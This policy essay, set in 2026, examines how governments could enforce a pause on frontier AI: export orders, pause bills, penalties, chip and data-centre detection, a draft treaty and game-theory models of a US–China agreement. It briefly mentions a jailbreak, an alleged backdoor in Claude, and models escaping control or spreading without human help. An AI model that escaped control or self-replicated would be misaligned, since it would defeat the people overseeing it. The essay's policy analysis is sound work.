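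On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, three days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most restricted model. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so within hours it suspended both models worldwide.

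The legal basis is US export rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if both people are in the same office in San Francisco. The government could use these rules to restrict who receives the technology without a law on AI safety.

The government was responding to a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon's chief executive had reported to the White House. Officials called the problem very serious but kept their evidence classified. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read a technical account of the method, thought the model was working as designed. Both models were still unavailable when the essay appeared later in June, but access had at least partly returned by July, when AISI was testing Mythos 5.

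The order shows that the US government can make a leading AI company withdraw a product almost at once, but it is a much weaker precedent for a pause. According to the essay, the order applied to models already on sale and followed an official's judgement instead of a rule known in advance. A ban on foreign users also does not stop American employees from training a new model in an American data centre, although it could slow a company that relies heavily on foreign researchers.

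Orders of this kind can also fail in court. In March a federal judge blocked the Defense Department from labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and also blocked an order for all federal agencies to stop using its products. She found that the government was probably retaliating against the company for its views. A second, parallel designation survived. A pause that rested on an official's discretion would invite the same challenge from every company it stopped. A statute with clear triggers would be easier to defend.

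### Two bills that would let the government stop a model

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. In October Politico published a different draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Both would rely on outside evaluators, but they give the government very different powers:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
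|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | The Commerce Department licenses them | They register with the department and certify themselves |
| Warning of imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if the department petitions it |
| What they can stop | Development or deployment | Release or use |
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same amounts, if they come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
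| State laws on frontier AI | Largely overridden | Largely overridden, and states also lose the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Details of the FRONTIER Act come from a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) and the bill-tracking sites BillTrack50 and PolicyRisk. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) gives the harm threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

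For a pause, the most important difference is whether the government has power over development. A government that can block only release or use would leave a company free to finish training a more capable model and wait. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, counts the ways Anthropic's draft handles containment failures and automated AI research as improvements on the FRONTIER Act. But he thinks the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

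After the June order, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want the Commerce Department to go through a judge. Judges can act within days in an emergency, so the petition need not be slow. The government would find it harder to prove a technical case from scratch to a court that owed its experts no deference. A compromise would let the Secretary issue a short emergency order and require a court to confirm it within a week or two.

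The draft was also weaker than what Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed to meet high safety standards. Anthropic promised to revise the October draft after safety advocates attacked it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. By the end of November, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas and opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz strongly supports both positions.

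Even the FRONTIER Act would not authorise a general pause. The Secretary could act only against models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but advocates of a pause usually argue that nobody can tell how close the danger is. A pause statute would need a trigger that officials could apply earlier, such as a compute threshold or a failed test. The bill was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page, and will lapse on 3 January 2027 if this Congress does not pass it.

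### How large the penalty would have to be

A mandate also needs a penalty that outweighs the gain from breaking it, after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. If a company expects a forbidden training run to bring in $50 billion and faces a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $100 billion.

Existing fines for breaking AI laws are far smaller. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is $67.2 billion annualized, so the maximum would be about $2 billion. A real fine would be lower, because the Commission would use the previous year's turnover and Anthropic has been growing quickly. At a 50% chance of detection, a $2 billion fine would deter only breaches worth less than $1 billion.

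California's SB 53, a law on transparency about frontier AI, caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. An American AI company could face a criminal fine 100 times as large under competition law for agreeing with rivals to pause. SB 53 doesn't ban training a more capable model, so its cap shows only how large a penalty legislators have so far been willing to set.

Legislators could raise the fines, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. A fine equal to Anthropic's entire annual revenue would still be a third less than $100 billion. A richer company such as Alphabet could pay that much, but it might also expect a larger gain.

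Taking away the gain works better. If a court orders the company to stop using the forbidden model, the company keeps the $50 billion only when nobody detects the breach. Call the gain G, the chance of detection p and the fine C. Breaking the pause now pays only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × C, which reduces the necessary fine a great deal when detection is likely:

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the company keeps the gain | Fine needed if it loses the gain |
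|---|---|---|
| 25% | $200 billion | $150 billion |
| 50% | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| 75% | $67 billion | $17 billion |
| 90% | $56 billion | $5.6 billion |

If the model were confiscated, even a $2 billion fine would be enough with a detection chance of a little over 96%. Confiscation has some precedent. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. A frontier developer would find it harder to prove that no copies remained, as Barnett argues, and its researchers would remember what they had learned. An injunction against using or selling the model would still remove most of the commercial gain, since a company can hardly sell a model to millions of people unnoticed. Secret use inside the company to speed up its own research is the more difficult case.

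A judge can also issue an injunction before a training run finishes, which matters when the developer expects a decisive advantage that no later fine could outweigh. If the company disobeys, the judge can impose escalating daily fines and jail the people responsible until they comply.

Cutting off chips or cloud computing could be more effective still. A law could require suppliers to stop serving a violator. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud and chips and $30 billion on Microsoft's, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. At its recent revenue rate, Anthropic would lose $5.6 billion for every month it could not run its models, or about $100 billion in 18 months, and it could not train a new model in the meantime. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so the government would have to act against it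 directly. The main drawback is that customers, possibly including hospitals or government departments, would lose the service too. A regulator could avoid most of that harm by cutting off only the computing used for training.

Holding executives personally liable avoids the problem of a company too small to pay its fine. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required American chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and anyone who wilfully certifies a false one can go to prison for up to 20 years. Congress could similarly require executives to certify that their companies had kept to a pause. An executive who lied would risk prison for only a fraction of the $50 billion. Engineers who knew about a secret training run would also have a strong reason to report it before someone else did, particularly if the law offered them immunity or a reward.

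## How forbidden training could be detected

A penalty deters a developer only if someone has a good chance of noticing the forbidden training run. The chips needed for frontier training are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. Inspectors could therefore start by finding the chips and then check what their owners do with them.

### From the factory to the data centre

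Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that most AI chips use a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. Those plants need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative supplier for this step at a similar scale.

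Inspectors could count parts at each of these stages and compare the totals. The memory makers' shipments should match the packages TSMC completes, and those should match the chips that Nvidia and other designers sell. If the totals differed, someone would have to explain where the missing parts went. Inspectors would also need access in China, which has a smaller chip industry of its own.

It is harder to account for chips that companies have already sold. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used counts by Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips:

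| Owner | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI identified | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Owners in China | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.4 million | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Some of those may be in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and 1 million Nvidia H100 chips there by 2025.

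Even a nearly complete register could miss enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. 29,000 H100s could carry out such a run in 100 days, and they make up only about 0.14% of the world's stock. But their owner would need to connect them into a cluster, which normally means putting them in one building, and a building large enough to hold them is hard to hide.

Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, but it looked for large sites and relied on public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. A government could also demand sales records, make owners register their chips, check electricity records and interview the people who build and maintain data centres.

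A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is easy to see from above. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to show exactly how small a data centre must be to escape detection, but smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings. They are also more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts.

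Inspectors can settle most doubts about a site by going inside, because racks of AI servers are unmistakable. They cannot visit every building, so they need the other evidence to decide where to look.

### A draft agreement based on chips

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have combined these checks in a draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead it, and it would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. It sets four limits:

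| Limit | Level | Rule above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored threshold | 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| Post-training threshold | 10²³ operations | No further training of models that already exist |
| Strict threshold | 10²⁴ operations | No training |
| Cluster size | Computing power or memory of 16 H100s | The owner must register the cluster and keep it in a monitored facility |

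The strict threshold is low, at about a third of the compute DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Scher and colleagues wanted a wide safety margin because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The separate limit on post-training would cover improvements like Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Volunteers could still train models, but they would need the inspectors' approval for a run the size of Covenant-72B.

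Scher and colleagues chose the cluster size to fit the thresholds. They expect developers to use less precise arithmetic, so they assume that an H100 sustains about 10¹⁵ operations a second, two and a half times the speed used to calculate the 29,000-chip figure. At that speed, 16 chips would reach the monitored threshold in about a week and the strict threshold in two years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would exceed the limit by accident.

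Owners would have 120 days to register their clusters and have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would reach every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest clusters to take about two years. Most large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

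Inside a monitored facility, inspectors would have to distinguish training from permitted use. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions, so limiting the speed of connections between chips would prevent large-scale training but leave most ordinary use possible. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from permitted use because much of its computing also goes into generating answers. Inspectors would therefore also need cameras, power measurements and records of what the chips are doing.

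Inspectors could check those records by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. If they reran a random 1% of the jobs, and a forbidden training run involved 300 false declarations, the chance of checking at least one of the 300 would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The agreement would also restrict research that could make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, including research on better AI chips, new ways to manufacture them, and methods of training outside monitored facilities. A technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Training runs above the monitored threshold could use only methods on an approved list. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. The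 technical body could also exempt some larger training runs for medicine or self-driving cars.

A state suspected of a breach would have five days to explain itself. If its answer did not satisfy the others, the agreement's governing council could send inspectors, and the state would have to let them in within 24 hours. If a breach were confirmed, the council could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the agreement would allow other states to sabotage, seize or bomb the chips. A state that did so would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended.

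Under this procedure, up to six days could pass before inspectors entered the site, not counting the council's deliberations. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, so a complaint would have to come very soon after training began.

The voting rule is a bigger weakness. At first the council would consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to approve any inspection. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on its own intelligence. The draft also allows at most 20 such inspections in any country each year, which is enough to follow up good leads but far too few to search for hidden sites at random.

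### Where enforcement would fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, including this one. They divide enforcement into three problems: uncontrolled acquisition (new chips that never enter the monitoring system), undetected capacity (existing chips outside the system) and escape from control (forbidden use of monitored chips).

They think uncontrolled acquisition of chips is manageable for now because there are few suppliers. If inspectors lost track of new chips, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. Control of factories is the weak point, because as developers need less computing power, they might be able to use simpler chips from smaller plants, which would be easier to build in secret. Even so, a secret chip factory would be bigger than a data centre large enough for forbidden training, so hidden data centres would become a problem first.

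Governments can also cut the power to a monitored building, which is a reliable last resort against escape from control. But that deprives customers of a useful service, so politicians would hesitate to do it on mere suspicion. Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips would let permitted work continue with fewer inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version that could withstand secret cheating by a state. Older chips without built-in security would still need external checks.

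Hidden computing capacity is the hardest part to detect. Investigators can find most clusters of about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They take the 10,000 figure from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The largest secret sites would also employ many people, any of whom might reveal them.

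If inspectors tracked all new chips, a hidden stock could not grow, and its chips would gradually wear out. But more efficient training could outweigh that loss. At the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 216 in three years. A secret project that had lost half its chips by then would still be much closer to a dangerous model than when it started.

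### Why the thresholds have to fall

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold permits more capable models and inspectors must find smaller clusters. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, using the speed Scher and colleagues assume and the sixfold yearly gain:

| Hidden cluster | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
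|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 117 days | 19 days | 3 days | 13 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 3.2 years | 195 days | 32 days | 5 days |
| 100 H100s | 32 years | 5.3 years | 325 days | 54 days |
| 16 H100s | 200 years | 33 years | 5.6 years | 338 days |

At the start of a pause, finding every cluster of 10,000 chips would be nearly enough, because a cluster of 1,000 would need more than three years to complete a forbidden training run. A year later, the smaller cluster would need little more than six months, and satellite images are far less reliable for finding clusters of that size. These figures assume that research continues at its recent pace, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training.

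Their ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations would also lose its safety margin over time. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ after about 2.6 years at the sixfold rate, or 4.2 years at a threefold rate. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If the technical body kept lowering the ban's threshold at the sixfold rate, it would reach 10²² operations after about 2.6 years. Sixteen chips can perform that many operations in a week, so the limit on the size of unmonitored clusters would have to be lowered too.

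On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that make this problem more urgent. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took considerably fewer, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes post-training.

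A rule that began at 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's models that year. California's SB 53 uses that threshold to define a frontier model. If a pause law copied it, Anthropic could keep training models with as much compute as most of its 2026 releases, and better methods would make them more capable each year. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes four proposals that set a compute limit. Two of them ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, though both require a licence or similar approval from 10²⁵. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. That flexibility looks more useful now that legislators can no longer assume a frontier model needs enormous amounts of compute.

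Kaplan's disclosure also shortens the time before developers could match a frontier model without breaking the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft. If the frontier model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that time would fall from 2.6 years to 1.9.

backslashN called the news very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan wrote only about "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but also that better methods have since cut the requirement by about two-thirds. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match Fable 5 with about 10²⁶ operations, and a ban that started there would barely stop it.

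Companies could also limit what a model achieves in training instead of how much compute the training uses. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss would not go out of date as training became more efficient, because it would still apply when a better method reached it with fewer operations.

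Kaplan supports shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he thinks a complete system would have to make up for several drawbacks of loss. One drawback is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a model could become much more capable while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure its loss, which makes the measure more useful for checking companies that already admit evaluators than for finding a secret project.

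### Limits on research

Research is harder to monitor than training because much of it needs little equipment. Barnett found that developers could have worked out about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important advances show their value only in large experiments, which are easier to detect.

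Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify or support limits on research, without deciding what research to ban. They fall into four groups:

| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Known AI organisations | Resident auditors, automated review of code, approval of research plans |
| Monitored chips | Review of training code for new methods, checks on what AI models are working on |
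| Spread of knowledge and models | Better security for algorithms, data and models that can do AI research |

He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would do most to expose secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known organisations he prefers software that screens their code and calls in a human inspector only when it finds something suspicious, because that would protect more of their commercial secrets.

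Reviews of training code would make secret discoveries less valuable. A team might find a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors monitored every large cluster, they could ask where the unfamiliar method had come from.

The law itself would deter most researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. Scher expects a ban to cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If a 90% cut in effort reduced the yearly efficiency gain by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, the gain would drop from sixfold to about 1.2-fold. A training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would still take 5.8 × 10²⁵ after three years. Progress would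 probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. But even a partly successful ban would give inspectors much more time before they had to look for very small clusters.

Automated research threatens that advantage. Interviews, employment records and whistleblower rewards all rely on a secret project needing skilled people, some of whom may resign or confess. A project that used AI models as researchers would employ far fewer people who could be questioned. Scher explains that most AI research currently requires both experts and chips, but with sufficiently capable models it would require only chips. Detection would then depend almost entirely on finding hidden data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the weakest part of enforcement.

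Monitoring AI models that do research would be easier to justify than monitoring human researchers, since few laws or moral objections protect a model's privacy. Inspectors could screen the models' work for forbidden research or let chips run only approved models. Scher warns that this would work only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster, because running a model takes few chips. He also suggests preventing the creation of models that can do this research, for instance by limiting code to 5% of the training data. That would be a drastic change for companies that sell models to write software, and it wouldn't affect models that already exist.

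Companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track that share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. But a legal limit on automation would be hard to apply. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October, it found that much of the evidence the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to combine that evidence.

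Compute is easier to audit. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log every job its chips run and publish how much of its compute goes to each purpose. In their example, pacing cuts the share used for research on new capabilities from 66% to 20%. They concede that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logs, but think more thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a company that has slowed sharply from one that has not, but it would not show how much a company's researchers had achieved with the remaining 20%.

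### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Barnett asks what could make a pause impossible even if governments later wanted one. He identifies 15 pathways and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| How hard to reverse | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; a new kind of AI that needs much less training compute, or models that become dangerous when they run for longer; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of a model that can survive and spread without human help |
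| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; better distributed training; the failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world or a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; a lack of credible penalties |

The pathways that are almost impossible to reverse mostly involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. A government cannot make thousands of researchers forget a better training method, though it can change its mind about inspections. Some pathways also lead to others. For example, if limits on research fail, more efficient training and better distributed training will probably follow.

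Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" to describe a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, one that could greatly help develop such a model, and one that someone could modify to do either. An AI that automates research might therefore qualify even if it could not hurt anyone directly. Companies would have a strong incentive to build one, partly because the danger would be less obvious than with a model that could design a weapon.

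Once such a model existed, governments would have to control how people use it. This is much harder than stopping its training, partly because the model can run on so few chips. Inspectors can also enforce a ban on large-scale training without asking what the training is for. During use, however, the same chips may help a chemistry student one minute and someone designing a poison the next, so inspectors would have to read the conversations or decide which models anyone may run.

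Nobody knows how close any of these points are, because developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it. Barnett therefore recommends preparations that do not commit a government to a pause. The government could locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips. It could also keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspection. Monitoring technology may take years to develop, so a government that waited until it wanted a pause would have to start by putting inspectors in every large data centre and switching off many of the chips.

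## Whether the United States and China could hold each other to a pause

A long American pause would require China to pause too, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up with frozen American models. Each government would then need to be able to detect cheating by the other and respond in time.

### What each side has said

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed account of how a verifiable freeze with China might come about. Such a freeze is Amodei's condition for a pause. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

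In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Development continues slowly until 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and both countries then pause until 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown". Rodriguez and Cox say economic growth would still roughly double every year under the slowdown.

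Actual talks between the two governments have been much more modest. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Brookings. Beijing announced this as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the governments to discuss pacing at the September session. That session took place within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that their summit produced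 no major breakthroughs.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination on AI security and said people should keep control of the technology, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

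None of these commitments limits training. Xi gives up little by asking for coordination, and his asking does not show that he would let American inspectors into Chinese data centres. But on the public record, the American president is at least as much of an obstacle to a joint pause as the Chinese one.

Chinese academics have been more openly sceptical. Five researchers wrote Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) after Anthropic raised the idea in June. They note that Anthropic had filed for its stock-market listing three days earlier, and they doubt that any state would voluntarily restrict its own capabilities. They argue that missile silos are easy to inspect, but a developer can secretly train a model in a private data centre. They also argue that AI would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated.

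The largest training clusters are hard to hide, as missile silos are, so the contrast between the two is overstated. The point about speed is stronger. The critics object most sharply, though, to a pause led by companies, which they think would fail unless states enforced it.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University supports the dialogue but worries that the two governments are undermining it. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Some Chinese academics would start with narrower steps, such as exchanging safety-testing methods and rehearsing responses to AI accidents.

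### The agreement as a game

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines whether two countries could keep a voluntary pause. A breakout is a secret advance by one country, and the response window is the time the other has to discover and answer it before it becomes decisive. A 1989 US government assessment of START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear arms, similarly distinguished between collecting evidence of cheating, judging whether the cheating mattered, and still having time to respond.

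Gan sets out the game in this order:

1. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each country decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to pause or to advance in secret.
4. If only one advances, the monitors may discover it within the response window.
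5. If they do, the other country chooses whether to restart its own development or keep waiting.

The payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one cheats and gets away with it, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

At the end of the game, a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it will restart. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if nobody discovers the breakout in time (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if somebody does (1.0 instead of 2.5). If p is the chance of discovery, cheating has no expected gain when p × 1.5 is at least (1 − p) × 0.7, which happens when p reaches about 32%.

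That determines how much monitoring the countries need. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitors would detect a hidden programme, and w the response window in months. The chance of at least one detection within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. So monitoring deters a breakout only if

m ≥ 0.383 / w

Monitoring also has to be worth paying for. It costs each country 27 × m, in the same units as the payoffs. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, so neither will accept an agreement unless

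m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

The two limits meet when the window w is 6.89 months. If w is shorter, deterring cheating requires monitoring that costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds, but only because that government has so much to lose. A reckless government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. With a window of 12 months, even the most monitoring the countries would pay for would catch it only 49% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires and cost more than three times what the agreement is worth to the countries.

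Nor does passing both tests guarantee that the countries will cooperate. If each expects the other to cheat, both will still race.

### Why the response window shrinks

During a pause the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but both keep installing chips. At the growth rate in Gan's scenario, a secret programme that begins two years into the pause has 16 times the compute it would have had on the first day. It catches up with the leader's frozen models sooner, so the leader has less time to respond, and monitors have to work faster:

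| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5, the most either country would pay, at month 18.9. Changing the terms of the agreement moves that date:

| Terms | Cooperation can last until |
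|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| A country needs one month to restart development | Month 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |

Matched safety research means the follower does as much safety work as the leader. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. If it has the same effect in the game, the value of pausing rises from 2.5 to 2.6. That makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

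If monitoring is cheap, the agreement does not break down at month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause has only about four months left by then and the leader would restart before a country that cheated could catch up. With cheap monitoring, the agreement could therefore last the full three years.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument and has no evidence of how much governments value control over AI. In the main example, that control is worth four times as much as survival without it. If it were worth six times as much, the minimum window would rise to 8.6 months and the agreement would last only about a year. At three times, the agreement could last about two and a half years. Trump's view that whoever wins AI, wins, suggests a higher value and therefore a shorter agreement.

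The example also assumes that each country would get half the control if both raced. The United States is ahead and may expect more. If it expected 55%, China would gain less from cooperating and the last date would fall to month 10.8. At 60%, the date would fall to month 2.9.

In the game, a race between the two countries carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of AI development, the chance is 80%, compared with 2.3% after a 36-month joint pause. With those risks, a country that caught the other breaking the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. The other country would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from breaking the pause. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

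A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily make a pause last longer. If development at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they would stop paying for monitoring at month 0.1. If monitoring cost half as much, they would stop at month 5.3.

Whether the agreement can work also depends on how far the follower trails the leader. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed frontier on one broad index, half the six-month lag that Gan assumes. In the simplest version of the catch-up model, halving the lag without changing how much the follower relies on the leader also halves the follower's catch-up time, to about six months. With a catch-up time that short, the agreement could never start at the main example's monitoring cost. But open-weight models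 trailed by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, which would give the leader more time than Gan assumes.

A follower that does more of its own research is also harder to hold to an agreement. If it is still six months behind but gets 41% of its progress from the leader instead of 81%, cooperation lasts only until month 2.5. If the two countries start with equal capability, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats, so an agreement is possible only if a short lead is not decisive. Cooperation could last until month 12.4 if a country needed to be 12 months ahead to win, but it could not start if six months were enough.

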